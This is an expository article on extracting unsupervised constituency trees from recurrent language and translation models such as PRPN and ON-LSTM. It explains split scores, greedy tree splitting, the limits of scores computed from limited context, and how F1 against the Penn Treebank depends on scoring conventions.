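# Measuring the syntax learned by neural language and translation models with induced constituency trees

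## Phrase structure and the networks being tested

An induced constituency tree groups a sentence's words into phrases, and those phrases into larger ones. Researchers extract it from a neural network that was never given such groupings in training. They compare it with the tree that a linguist or a parsing program gives the same sentence, and treat the agreement as a measure of how much syntax the network learned from plain text. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2020 and concern recurrent networks, then the usual design for language modelling and machine translation. Transformers have since replaced them for both tasks, but researchers were still inducing and scoring trees in 2025 and 2026.

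### Constituents and the tests for them

Some neighbouring words in a sentence belong together more closely than others. eCampusOntario's *Identifying phrases*, a chapter of an open linguistics textbook, defines a constituent as "any group of words that acts together within a sentence". Linguists identify constituents by making small changes to a sentence and asking speakers whether the result is still acceptable.

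In the replacement test, a linguist swaps a string of words for a pronoun or another short stand-in. In *the cat sat on the mat*, *the cat* passes because *it sat on the mat* is a good sentence. *The mat* (*the cat sat on it*), *on the mat* (*the cat sat there*) and *sat on the mat* (*the cat did so*) also pass, but English has no stand-in for *cat sat* or *on the*. The second test is whether the string can stand alone as an answer. *On the mat* can answer "Where did the cat sit?", but no question has the answer *sat on the*. The third test is omission. Dropping *on the mat* leaves a complete sentence, whereas dropping *on the* leaves *the cat sat mat*.

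These results support the tree ((the cat) (sat (on (the mat)))), in which each pair of brackets encloses one constituent. The five constituents are the whole sentence (words 1 to 6), *the cat* (1 to 2), *sat on the mat* (3 to 6), *on the mat* (4 to 6) and *the mat* (5 to 6). A span is a stretch of adjacent words identified by its first and last positions, and a tree can be described as a set of spans.

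An online syntax textbook from the University of Pennsylvania treats passing one of these tests as showing that a string is a constituent, but warns that constituents sometimes fail. In the cat sentence, for example, *the mat* passes the pronoun test but fails the omission test, because *the cat sat on* sounds unfinished. The same string can also pass a test in one sentence and fail it in another. In the eCampusOntario chapter's examples, *it* can replace *a movie* in *the students saw a movie after class*, but in *the students saw a movie about dinosaurs*, *it* can replace only the longer *a movie about dinosaurs*.

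The same string of words can also have two trees. *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (Williams, Drozdov and Bowman, 2017) uses the example *I saw the man with the telescope*. If *with the telescope* forms a constituent with *man*, the man has the telescope, but if it attaches to *saw the man*, the speaker has it. So a tree records something about how the words' meanings combine that their order doesn't determine.

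### Treebanks, parsers and kinds of tree

Instead of running these tests by hand on thousands of newspaper sentences, researchers use a treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with trees. For English, this has nearly always been the Penn Treebank. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes its first phase, which ran from 1989 to 1992 and covered over 4.5 million words of American English. More than half of those words were annotated with phrase structure, including about a million from Dow Jones news stories.

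A rule-based parser named Fidditch produced the first version of the trees, leaving unattached any fragments it could not place with certainty. Annotators then used a mouse to join the fragments, correct mistakes and delete surplus brackets. After a few months' practice, they worked at speeds from about 750 to well over 1,000 words an hour. The project simplified the trees to keep annotation fast. Annotators could not consistently tell a verb's arguments (what the verb requires) from its adjuncts (optional additions), so the project stopped requiring them to choose. It also left out brackets inside most noun phrases up to the main noun, so *Battle-tested industrial managers here* is a single group of four words. When a phrase could attach in two places with no difference in meaning, annotators could record both with a special notation.

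An induced tree can therefore differ from the Penn Treebank without being wrong about English. The treebank carefully and consistently follows one set of conventions, some of which its makers chose to save time.

For text outside a treebank, researchers use a trained parser, a program that learns from annotated sentences how to assign trees to new ones. In *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025) ran a parser called SuPar over their English test text and used its output as the reference trees against which they scored the induced ones. This makes any amount of text usable, but the reference trees can then include the parser's mistakes. In *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon*, Shen, Lin and colleagues (2017) point out that such parsers do very well on well-formed sentences, but that only major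 languages have the treebanks to train them and that people often break grammatical rules, for example in tweets.

A labelled tree names each phrase, as in (S (NP the cat) (VP sat (PP on (NP the mat)))), where S is the sentence, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase and PP a prepositional phrase. An unlabelled tree keeps only the brackets. Trees also differ in how many parts a constituent may have. In a binary tree, every constituent longer than one word divides into exactly two parts, so a sentence of *n* words has *n* − 1 such constituents, counting the sentence itself. The tree above is one of 42 possible binary trees for six words. A flat tree lets a constituent have three or more parts, as the Penn Treebank does with *the old grey cat*. A binary tree has to add two groups inside that phrase that no annotator marked, for example (the (old (grey cat))).

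Induced trees are mostly unlabelled and binary, while the treebank's trees are labelled and often flat, so they need some adjustment before they can be compared. Williams and colleagues used tools from the Stanford Parser to convert the treebank's trees into unlabelled binary ones. Both sets of trees then have the same form, but some brackets in the reference trees come from a conversion rule.

### Language models and translation models

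A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, a chapter of their textbook, set out the recurrent version. The network takes in one word at a time and maintains a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what has gone before. At step *t* it combines the vector for the current word, eₜ, with the previous hidden state:

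hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W eₜ)

Here U and W are tables of learned weights and g is a fixed non-linear function. Another table of weights turns hₜ into probabilities over the vocabulary. The penalty at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. For example, if *mat* comes after *the cat sat on the*, a low probability for *mat* gives a large penalty. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty, and no part of this procedure refers to phrases.

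Simple recurrent networks are poor at carrying information over long stretches. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second store, the cell state cₜ, and gates that control what enters and leaves it. The original design had no means of clearing the store. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that on a continuous stream of input the state could grow without limit until the network broke down, and their remedy was the forget gate. In the standard LSTM the update is

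cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ ĉₜ, and hₜ = oₜ ∘ tanh(cₜ)

where ∘ multiplies two lists number by number. The forget gate fₜ holds one value between 0 and 1 for each unit of the cell state: near 1 the old content survives, near 0 it disappears. The input gate iₜ controls how much of the new content ĉₜ goes in, and the output gate oₜ controls how much of the cell state shows up in the hidden state. The network computes all three gates afresh at every word, from that word and the previous hidden state.

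The forget gate is relevant to syntax because the end of a constituent is a sensible place to discard information. After *the cat*, for example, the model may still need to store that the subject is singular, but it hardly needs to store that its first word was *the*. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2018) built on this connection in *Ordered Neurons*. They note that an ordinary LSTM's gates act on each unit independently, which makes any hierarchy among the units hard to see, so their ON-LSTM imposes an order on the units. Both ON-LSTM and the earlier PRPN, by Shen, Lin and colleagues, are language models designed so that a tree can be extracted from their internal values.

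Language models are usually evaluated by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability a model assigns to each word of unseen text. Lower is better. A model that gave every word a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50, the same as guessing at random among fifty equally likely words. *Ordered Neurons* lists perplexities on the Penn Treebank's language-modelling test of 78.4 for a large LSTM from 2014 and 57.3 for a better-tuned one from 2017. A drop like that could come from better syntax or from better knowledge of which words tend to occur together, and we can't tell which from perplexity alone.

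A translation model of the same period had two recurrent networks, in what is called an encoder-decoder design. The encoder produces a hidden state for each word of the source sentence, and the decoder uses those states to produce the translation word by word. The penalty is again −log *p* for each word, here the words of a human translation, and it trains both networks together. Training therefore shapes the encoder's states to help the decoder. If treating *on the mat* as a group makes it easier to produce *auf der Matte*, training could in principle favour states that do so.

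BLEU scores the output by its overlap with one or more human translations. It calculates the share of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, that also occur in the human version, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the output is too short. If the human version is *the cat sat on the mat* and the system produces *the cat sat on a mat*, the shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and the score is about 0.54, or 54 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. In practice researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, and the calculation, like that of perplexity, doesn't involve trees.

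### Whether phrase structure forms, and how to find out

These networks receive only strings, but there is some reason to expect them to learn phrase structure. In *the cats on the mat sleep*, the verb agrees with *cats*, not with the nearer *mat*, and a model that treats *the cats on the mat* as a unit whose main noun is *cats* will predict *sleep* more reliably. But a network might also predict most verb forms correctly from word associations and rough position, since the noun just before a verb is often its subject.

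Part of the interest comes from the study of language acquisition. Shen, Tan and colleagues remark that children do not get annotated parse trees either. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument holds that what children hear is too limited to determine a grammar, so some of the grammar must be innate. A network with no built-in grammar that recovered phrases from text would be evidence against the strongest versions of that argument. It is less clear how strong that evidence would be, because a network trained on a newspaper corpus is a poor model of a child, and its architecture may carry biases of its own. Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing*, still present the task as a question about acquisition. They add that recent methods based on large language models can produce good trees without learning an explicit grammar, meaning a set of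 reusable phrase types and rules with probabilities. There is also a practical motive, because treebanks are expensive and specific to one language and subject area, as *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) notes.

The other motive is interpretability, or explaining what goes on inside a trained network. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, argue that constituents could help explain how large language models behave, although nobody designed the models to encode them. They also note that a network may not use a tree even if the tree can be recovered from its internal values.

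Researchers have studied this question in three ways. One is to train a classifier or a small tree-building program on the hidden states, with treebank or parser trees as the correct answers. Shi and colleagues did this in 2016 with the encoders of translation systems. In *Encodings of Source Syntax*, Chang and Rafferty (2020) trained models to translate from English into six languages. They then used the encoder's state for each word to predict the names of the constituents above it (for *mat*, a noun phrase, then a prepositional phrase, then a verb phrase). The encoders learned similar syntax whatever the target language, and on several tasks, predictions from their states were more accurate than those of recurrent networks trained directly for the task. This is good evidence that the states contain syntactic information. But the classifier was also trained on trees, so some of its accuracy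 may come from that training rather than from the encoder.

Another way is to test the network's behaviour without examining its internals. A widely used test set, BLiMP, consists of pairs such as *Angela likes Connie* and *Angela like Connie*, and the model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In a less common test, Liu and colleagues gave people and ChatGPT one example of a speaker who shortens *She had an idea* to *she had*, and asked how he would shorten a new sentence. Both tended to delete whole constituents. On one set of matched sentences, people did so 93% of the time in English and 97% in Chinese, and ChatGPT 87% and 43%, all above chance. A small LSTM without pretraining needed about fifty examples to reach the English and Chinese rates in the first version of the task. Such behaviour shows that a model uses something like phrases, but one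 correct answer seldom determines a whole tree, so Liu and colleagues had to combine the responses to many examples to reconstruct one.

Tree induction, the third approach, derives a complete tree for every sentence from the network, without training the network or a separate classifier on reference trees. Researchers use reference trees only to score the results, usually by F1, a measure of how many constituents two trees share. In some experiments, the network has a component that builds trees and learns to do so while training on another task, which is called latent tree learning. In others, the network is an ordinary language or translation model, and researchers compute a tree from its hidden states or other internal values after training. Both methods produce a tree for every sentence, whether or not the network has learned any phrases.

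## Reading a tree out of a recurrent language model

PRPN and ON-LSTM assign a number to each word in a sentence, and a short program turns the sequence of numbers into a tree. Each number should reflect how high in the tree the sentence splits just before that word. Papers call this number syntactic distance, depth or height, and the term split score covers all three.

### A tree as a row of numbers

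In *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Better Language Modeling*, Du, Lin and colleagues (2020) define the score between two neighbouring words as the height of the lowest node in the tree that covers both. Single words have height 1, and a constituent is one higher than the taller of its two parts. In ((the cat) (sat (on (the mat)))), *the cat* and *the mat* have height 2, *on the mat* 3, *sat on the mat* 4 and the whole sentence 5. If we write each score under the second word of its pair, we get *cat* 2, *sat* 5, *on* 4, *the* 3 and *mat* 2.

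We recover the tree by dividing the sentence at the highest score, then dividing each part at its own highest score, until only single words remain. A sentence of *n* words has *n* − 1 gaps between words and a binary tree of *n* − 1 constituents, so the scores determine the whole tree. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten would leave the tree unchanged. Du and colleagues trace the linguistic use of such distances to Levelt in 1974.

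This representation suits neural networks because they are trained by small adjustments. Training can raise a score by a hundredth, but it can't gradually change whether a tree contains *the cat* as a constituent.

### PRPN: scores that limit attention

PRPN stands for parsing-reading-predict network, after its three parts. The parsing network calculates the split scores, the reading network (a modified LSTM) takes in the words, and the predict network gives the probabilities for the next word.

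For word *i*, the parsing network combines the word's vector eᵢ with the vectors of the words just before it, five of them in the Penn Treebank language model:

aᵢ = ReLU(W[eᵢ₋₅, …, eᵢ] + b)

dᵢ = ReLU(V aᵢ + b′)

Here W, V, b and b′ are learned weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and dᵢ is the split score. The calculation is a convolution, so the same weights apply at every position in the sentence. The window covers only six words, but Shen, Lin and colleagues cite a 2008 finding by Roark and Hollingshead that local information can be enough to identify the words where constituents begin and end.

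Training provides no target values for the split scores, which have an effect only through the reading network. An ordinary LSTM passes on only its latest state, so information stored at *cat* has to survive every later update. The reading network keeps up to fifteen earlier states and takes a weighted average of them at each word, an operation called attention. The split scores determine which earlier states can enter the average.

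Shen, Lin and colleagues reason that a word at the start of a large constituent depends on more of the preceding text than a word inside a small one. *Sat* begins the verb phrase, whose neighbour in the tree is *the cat*, so both earlier words are relevant to it. *Mat* only completes *the mat*. The model should therefore reach back from word *t* as far as the nearest earlier word with a higher split score, and no further. Since an all-or-nothing rule would leave training nothing to adjust gradually, PRPN compares the scores of words *j* and *t* softly:

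α(j, t) = [hardtanh(τ(dₜ − dⱼ)) + 1] / 2

The hardtanh function leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips all others to −1 or 1. The constant τ sets the sharpness of the comparison, and in the word-level language models it was 10. At that setting, α is 1 if the score of word *t* is higher than that of word *j* by 0.1 or more, and 0 if it is lower by 0.1 or more. Between those points α rises in a straight line and is 0.5 when the scores are equal.

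The gate for an earlier word *i* is the product of the comparisons for all the words between *i* and *t*:

g(i, t) = α(i+1, t) × α(i+2, t) × … × α(t−1, t)

If any factor in the product is zero, the gates to word *i* and every word before it are closed. No words lie between word *t* and the word just before it, so that gate is always fully open. The formula also describes a search that moves backwards from word *t* and stops at each word *j* with probability 1 − α(j, t). The gate for word *i* is the probability that the search reaches word *i*.

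The table gives the scores for the cat sentence. They are in the right order for its tree, and the first *the* has a score of 0.

| Word | Split score | Smallest constituent containing it and the previous word | Earlier words with an open gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | the cat | the |
| sat | 5 | the whole sentence | the, cat |
| on | 4 | sat on the mat | sat |
| the | 3 | on the mat | on |
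| mat | 2 | the mat | the (the second one) |

At each word, the reading network measures how well the current input matches each stored state, turns the matches into weights, multiplies each weight by its gate and rescales the results. The weighted average of the stored states then replaces the previous state in an otherwise normal LSTM update. The predict network also needs gates, but those for the next word depend on a score that the model can't calculate until it receives that word. It therefore estimates the score from aₜ, using a separate set of weights.

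The language-modelling penalty can train the scores because they affect the predictions. Suppose the model has processed *the cats on the mat* and the next word is *sleep*. The plural *cats* favours *sleep* over *sleeps*, but its gate is open only if the estimated score for the next word exceeds the scores of *on*, *the* and *mat*. If the estimate is slightly below the score of *on*, the gate is partly closed and the model may give *sleep* too low a probability. Training then raises the estimate or lowers the score of *on*, which brings the scores closer to the correct tree, where the highest division comes just before *sleep*. This correction works only while the two scores are within 0.1 of each other, because beyond that α is flat and a small change in either score doesn't affect the penalty.

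The released code, *model_PRPN.py*, follows this design. The parsing component passes one set of gates to the reading network and another to the predict network. The model also stores the raw scores so that a separate program can build the tree from them.

The gates improved prediction. On the Penn Treebank test, Shen, Lin and colleagues measured a perplexity of 61.98 for the full model, 64.42 when they removed the parsing network and used ordinary attention, and 65.81 for their own two-layer LSTM. But restricting attention in this way could help even if the restrictions don't fall at phrase boundaries.

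During training, the stretches that different words reach back over can also overlap in ways that no tree allows. To prevent this at test time, Shen, Lin and colleagues set τ to infinity, which makes every comparison 0 or 1, and they prove that any two stretches are then either nested or separate. Suppose that word 5 reached back to word 1, but word 7 only to word 3. Word 5 must outscore word 3 to reach past it, and word 7 must outscore word 5 for the same reason. But word 7 stops at word 3, so word 3 must outscore word 7, which contradicts the first two conditions.

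### ON-LSTM: scores that count erasures

Shen, Tan and colleagues considered PRPN unwieldy in practice. Their ON-LSTM has no separate parsing network and takes its split scores from the LSTM's own memory.

The design of ON-LSTM starts from the path between a word and the top of the tree. At *mat*, the path runs through *the mat*, *on the mat*, *sat on the mat* and the sentence. Ideally, the cell state would hold information about each of these constituents and keep it longer for the larger ones. ON-LSTM therefore orders the units of the cell state by how long their information is meant to last, with the longest-lasting at the top. To erase a unit, the model must also erase every unit below it.

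A function called cumulative softmax, or cumax, enforces the order. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and cumax takes their running total. If softmax gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1), cumax gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 1). The first list can be understood as each unit's probability of being the first one the model keeps, and the second as each unit's probability of being kept at all. A definite boundary would produce 0s followed by 1s, and cumax produces a gradual version of this pattern that training can adjust.

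The model uses the function in two master gates:

Fₜ = cumax(W₁eₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

Iₜ = 1 − cumax(W₂eₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

The values of the master forget gate Fₜ rise towards 1 from the lowest unit to the highest, and those of the master input gate Iₜ fall towards 0. The overlap between them is ωₜ = Fₜ ∘ Iₜ, and within it the ordinary forget and input gates, fₜ and iₜ, still operate. The full update is

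cₜ = [fₜ ∘ ωₜ + (Fₜ − ωₜ)] ∘ cₜ₋₁ + [iₜ ∘ ωₜ + (Iₜ − ωₜ)] ∘ ĉₜ

In a memory of six units with Fₜ = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) and Iₜ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), units 1 and 2 lose their old content and receive new content, while units 5 and 6 stay unchanged. Units 3 and 4 are in the overlap, so the ordinary gates control them individually. These two units are meant to represent constituents that began earlier and are still incomplete, and the current word adds to them.

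In a constituency tree, when a large constituent ends, every smaller constituent still open inside it ends too. Erasure in ON-LSTM works similarly, since clearing a high unit clears all the lower ones. The more ON-LSTM erases at a word, the larger the constituent that has just ended should be.

In the cat sentence, the only constituent containing both *cat* and *sat* is the whole sentence, so at *sat* the model could keep what it has stored about the sentence and erase the rest. *Sat* and *on* are also both in *sat on the mat*, so at *on* it should keep more. It should keep still more at the next word, *the*, and most at *mat*. The amount erased then falls from *sat* to *mat*, in the same order as the heights.

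Describing this argument in terms of constituents ending makes it sound stronger than it is. No constituent longer than one word ends just before *on*, *the* or *mat*, and all the longer constituents open at those points continue to the end of the sentence. The model will erase more at *on* than at *the* only if it has given each level of the path its own share of memory, which the architecture allows but the training doesn't require.

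The split score is the expected number of units that the master forget gate erases. If the gate has D values, then

dₜ = D − (Fₜ₁ + Fₜ₂ + … + FₜD)

For the gate (0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 1), the score is 4 − 2.3 = 1.7. A gate of (0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1) erases less and scores 0.6.

The score does not include what the ordinary forget gate removes within the overlap. The published model had 1,150 units in a hidden layer, and each value of a master gate controlled ten neighbouring units, which kept the number of extra weights small.

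That model had three stacked layers. Each layer has its own cell state and master forget gate, so it produces its own row of scores and its own tree, and nothing in the training makes the three trees agree. The second layer's trees were much closer to the treebank's, with an average F1 of 47.7, against 20.0 for the first layer and 36.6 for the third. Shen, Tan and colleagues suggest that the outer layers may concentrate on local information because they are next to the input words and the output predictions. Choosing the second layer for its higher F1 relies on reference trees, although the network never received any. *Inducing Constituency Trees through Neural Machine Translation* (Htut, Cho and Bowman, 2019) uses both designs as translation decoders and reports each layer separately.

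### Greedy splitting

Both models rely on the same procedure for turning scores into a tree. It takes the word *i* with the highest split score and forms

((words before i) (word i (words after i)))

It then splits the words before *i* and the words after *i* in the same way, until only single words remain. The procedure is greedy because it never reconsiders a split. *test_phrase_grammar.py*, the test program released with PRPN, implements it in about twenty lines.

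Take the scores from the table: *cat* 1, *sat* 5, *on* 4, *the* 3 and *mat* 2, with 0 for the first word.

1. *Sat* has the highest score, so the first step gives ((the cat) (sat (on the mat))).
2. *The cat* has only two words and can divide in only one way.
3. Within *on the mat*, the highest score belongs to *on*. No words come before it in this part, so the result is (on (the mat)).

The finished tree is ((the cat) (sat (on (the mat)))), which is correct.

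The damage from a wrong score depends on which other scores it overtakes. If the network gives *mat* a score of 4.5 instead of 2, the first division still comes before *sat*, but *mat* now has the highest score within *on the mat*, and the tree becomes ((the cat) (sat ((on the) mat))). The constituent *the mat* has been replaced by *on the*, which fails the constituent tests. With a score of 6, *mat* would split off from the rest of the sentence, giving (((the cat) (sat (on the))) mat), and three of the five constituents would be wrong. A score of 3.5 would not have changed the tree, because *on* would still have had the highest score in its part.

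The first word's score describes the gap between it and whatever came before the sentence, but the program treats it like any other score. If the first *the* scored 6, the program would separate it from everything else and lose the phrase *the cat*. *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons* (Zhang, 2020) therefore defines the height of the gap after the first word as the larger of the first two words' scores.

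The program breaks ties in favour of the earliest word, so a network that scored every word equally would get a fully right-branching tree, in which each word groups with everything after it. More generally, the rule always separates word *i* from the words that follow it. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019) prove in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* that this prevents the rule from producing some trees and favours right-branching ones.

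### The linking assumption

Neither model's training involves heights in a tree. Researchers interpret the scores as heights afterwards. Dyer and colleagues use the term "linking hypothesis" for the idea behind ON-LSTM's scores, that the model forgets more when more constituents close. Interpreting PRPN's scores requires a similar assumption, that the model attends further back when a higher division has just occurred.

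All the results from these models depend on this step. A poor induced tree may mean that the network learned no phrases, or that it represents them somewhere other than in the chosen quantity. If the tree is good, the quantity at least correlates with height, but the correlation may come from something simpler, such as the quantity's tendency to rise before verbs.

Some support for PRPN's scores comes from a version that Shen, Lin and colleagues trained on single characters. Its scores tended to be highest between the last letter of a word and the following space, so attention from within a word reached back only to the last space. The model had learned to treat words as units without being given them. But written English marks word boundaries with a space and has no similar character to mark the end of a noun phrase.

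There is also reason to expect a mismatch, because a language model benefits from keeping any information that helps it predict later words, even after a constituent has ended. Zhang gives the example *the white shirt and blue jeans*, where *white shirt* and *blue jeans* should be separate constituents. After *white shirt and*, keeping *white shirt* helps the model predict another colour and another piece of clothing. Zhang suggests that this may be why ON-LSTM often divides complex noun phrases in the wrong places.

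Du and colleagues tested the connection more directly by giving ON-LSTM treebank trees during training. They converted the trees into heights and penalised the model whenever two of its scores were in the wrong order. When they applied this penalty to the gate that the language model used, prediction barely improved. They then added a second master forget gate, trained it to match the treebank, and left the original gate for prediction. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank test fell from 56.2 to 55.7. Both gates drew on the same underlying values, so syntactic information was of some use to the model. But the pattern of erasure that suits prediction seems to differ from the one that reproduces the treebank's trees. Some of the difference may come from the treebank's conventions, since Du and colleagues had to add nodes to its flat phrases to make them binary.

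Newer designs handle this problem in different ways. The syntactic language models in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) predict a single sequence containing both the words and the tree. This removes the need to interpret a gate, but the models need trees to learn from. The model in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* produces a tree as a by-product of compressing the sentence. It still needs the linking assumption that the groups that compress well are also the phrases.

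### Scores without the rest of the sentence

PRPN and ON-LSTM compute each word's split score before reading any of the words after it. Htut, Cho and Bowman (2018), in *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*, gave this as one reason to doubt that PRPN could learn to parse reliably. PRPN uses even less context, because its scores depend only on the last few words.

*The Limitations of Limited Context for Constituency Parsing* (Li and Risteski, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with the sentences *I drink coffee with milk* and *I drink coffee with friends*. In the first, *coffee with milk* is a constituent, so the division before *coffee* should be higher in the tree than the one before *with*. In the second, *drink coffee* is a constituent, so the division before *with* should be higher. But the sentences are identical up to and including *with*, so the model gives *coffee* the same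 score in both sentences, and does the same for *with*. At least one of the trees must therefore be wrong.

Li and Risteski prove this with an artificial grammar whose sentences differ only in the last word, which determines where the opening stretch divides. With a hundred equally likely last words, the same opening has a hundred correct divisions, one for each word. The model's scores for the opening are the same every time, so they can be right for at most one sentence in a hundred, and a larger grammar can make that share arbitrarily small. Letting the model see a fixed number of words ahead doesn't help, because the grammar can place that many words that are the same in every sentence before the last one.

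Li and Risteski show that if the scores can depend on the whole sentence, suitable scores exist for the most probable tree of every sentence, whatever the grammar. They also show that ON-LSTM's master forget gates could encode any binary tree for a sentence of *n* words with only *n* − 1 values each. The gates therefore have enough capacity, and the restriction comes from calculating them before the network has read the whole sentence. These results don't show what a network will learn or how often English sentences resemble the artificial ones.

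Zhang's examination of ON-LSTM's trees suggests that the problem does occur in newspaper English. A word such as *after* can introduce a clause (*after prices fell*) or a short phrase (*after 2 hours*), and the model has to score it before reading what follows. When the verb shows that a verb phrase has begun, the model can still raise only the verb's own score. In *before prices stabilize*, ON-LSTM put the highest division before *stabilize*, so the clause never appeared as a constituent. Zhang checked thirty subordinate clauses in the trees of five separately trained copies. Depending on the copy, the highest division came just before the main or auxiliary verb in 67% to 90% of the clauses, whereas in the treebank it was always at the edge of the clause. The explanation is Zhang's conjecture, which could be tested with a model trained to use context on both sides.

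This kind of wrong tree can arise even if the network eventually represents the correct structure. By the end of *I drink coffee with friends*, its hidden state may well reflect that *with friends* modifies *drink*. But greedy splitting uses the scores that the model calculated earlier, at *coffee* and *with*, and the model never revises those scores.

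## Scoring an induced tree against a treebank or a parser

To measure how much syntax the split scores contain, researchers count the spans that each induced tree shares with a reference tree.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose that a network's split scores for the cat sentence produce ((the cat) ((sat on) (the mat))), whereas the reference tree is ((the cat) (sat (on (the mat)))). Every possible tree for this sentence contains the six one-word spans and the span of the whole sentence, so agreement on those seven is no evidence about the network. Researchers call them trivial spans and usually leave them out. The other spans are these:

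| Span | Words | In the induced tree | In the reference tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | the cat | yes | yes |
| 3 to 6 | sat on the mat | yes | yes |
| 3 to 4 | sat on | yes | no |
| 4 to 6 | on the mat | no | yes |
| 5 to 6 | the mat | yes | yes |

Precision is the share of the induced spans that also occur in the reference tree, here 3/4. Recall is the share of the reference spans that also occur in the induced tree, here 3/4 as well. F1 is their harmonic mean:

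F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result is 0.75, or 75 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. If the induced tree has *I* spans, the reference tree has *R*, and *M* of them match, the formula simplifies to 2*M* / (*I* + *R*), which here is 6/8. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a program can't get a high F1 by proposing one safe phrase per sentence, or by proposing many phrases in the hope that some are right.

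The score is unlabelled, so a span matches if its first and last words are right, whatever kind of phrase it is. *Sat on the* is only one word short of the verb phrase, but it gets no credit, the same as *cat sat*. A single wrong split score can therefore lower F1 a lot. When *mat* wrongly received the highest score in the sentence, the tree was (((the cat) (sat (on the))) mat). Only *the cat* matches the reference, so F1 is 25.

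### The ceiling for binary trees

A binary tree for *n* words has *n* − 2 non-trivial spans, so comparing two binary trees for the same sentence gives equal precision, recall and F1, as in the example above. The Penn Treebank's trees are often flat, however, and no binary tree can reach an F1 of 100 against a flat tree.

In *the old grey cat slept*, the treebank leaves *the old grey cat* as one group of four words, so the reference tree has a single non-trivial span, words 1 to 4. A binary tree for five words has three such spans. At best, these are words 1 to 4 and two smaller spans inside them, such as *old grey cat* and *grey cat*. Recall is then 1/1, precision is 1/3 and F1 is 50. The four words can be grouped into a binary tree in five ways, and all five score 50 because the treebank marks no structure inside the group.

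If the reference tree has *R* non-trivial spans, the best F1 for a binary tree is 2*R* / (*n* − 2 + *R*). For a whole test set, the ceiling depends on how flat the annotation is. Shen, Lin and colleagues give an upper bound of 88.1 for WSJ10, the 7,422 Wall Street Journal sentences that have at most ten words after the removal of punctuation and null elements (the treebank's placeholders for words that are understood but absent). The best binary trees contain every reference span, so their recall is 100%. If F1 is computed over all the spans together, 88.1 implies a precision of about 79%, so roughly one span in five in these trees has no counterpart in the treebank.

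Kim, Dyer and Rush (2019), in *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction*, calculated ceilings for sentences of all lengths by converting the reference trees to binary form and scoring the results against the originals. The ceiling was 84.3 for the WSJ test set and 81.1 for the Chinese Penn Treebank test set.

The ceiling can also be used to convert an F1 score into recall. If every induced tree is binary, the test set fixes *I* and *R*, and only *M* depends on the model, so the F1 over all spans divided by the ceiling equals the recall. For example, Kim, Dyer and Rush measured an F1 of 45.6 for ON-LSTM over all the spans of the WSJ test set, where the ceiling was 84.7. Its trees therefore contained about 54% of the treebank's constituents. Precision was about 40%, so about three in five of the model's spans were not in the treebank, though some of those were spans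 that any binary tree has to add.

### Conventions that change the score

Two studies can use the same sentences and annotation but produce F1 scores that aren't comparable, because the score depends on several choices about how to count.

The score depends on whether we count trivial spans. If we include the whole sentence, the induced tree for the cat sentence has four matches out of five and scores 80 instead of 75. If we include the single words too, it has ten out of eleven and scores 91. The effect is largest for short sentences, where trivial spans make up more of the total. Shen, Lin and colleagues discard trivial spans because they "could not be gotten wrong".

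Researchers can also convert the reference trees to binary form before scoring, as Williams and colleagues did. This raises the ceiling to 100 but makes the score depend on the conversion rule. Suppose that the rule turns *the old grey cat* into (the (old (grey cat))). The five possible groupings, which all scored 50 against the flat tree, now get different scores:

| Induced grouping | F1 against the flat phrase | F1 against the converted phrase |
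|---|---|---|
| (the (old (grey cat))) | 50 | 100 |
| (the ((old grey) cat)) | 50 | 67 |
| ((the old) (grey cat)) | 50 | 67 |
| ((the (old grey)) cat) | 50 | 33 |
| (((the old) grey) cat) | 50 | 33 |

Most people would probably accept the rule's choice for this phrase. But a rule that always groups to the right treats *battle-tested industrial managers* and *stock market crash* the same way, and only the first has a right-branching meaning. The flat reference gives every model a lower score than it could deserve, while the converted one can favour models that group words as the rule does. Kim, Dyer and Rush describe scoring against the original trees as the convention.

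Punctuation can matter more than either of these. Suppose we keep the full stop at the end of the cat sentence as a seventh word. The treebank attaches it directly to the top of the tree, beside the subject and the verb phrase. In an induced tree that is otherwise right, the score depends on where the full stop goes. If it splits off first, giving (((the cat) (sat (on (the mat)))) .), four of the five induced spans match and F1 is 89. If it joins *mat*, every phrase that ends in *mat* becomes one word too long, so only *the cat* still matches and F1 drops to 22. If we delete the full stop before comparing the trees, both score 100. The scores of trivial trees are just as sensitive to punctuation.

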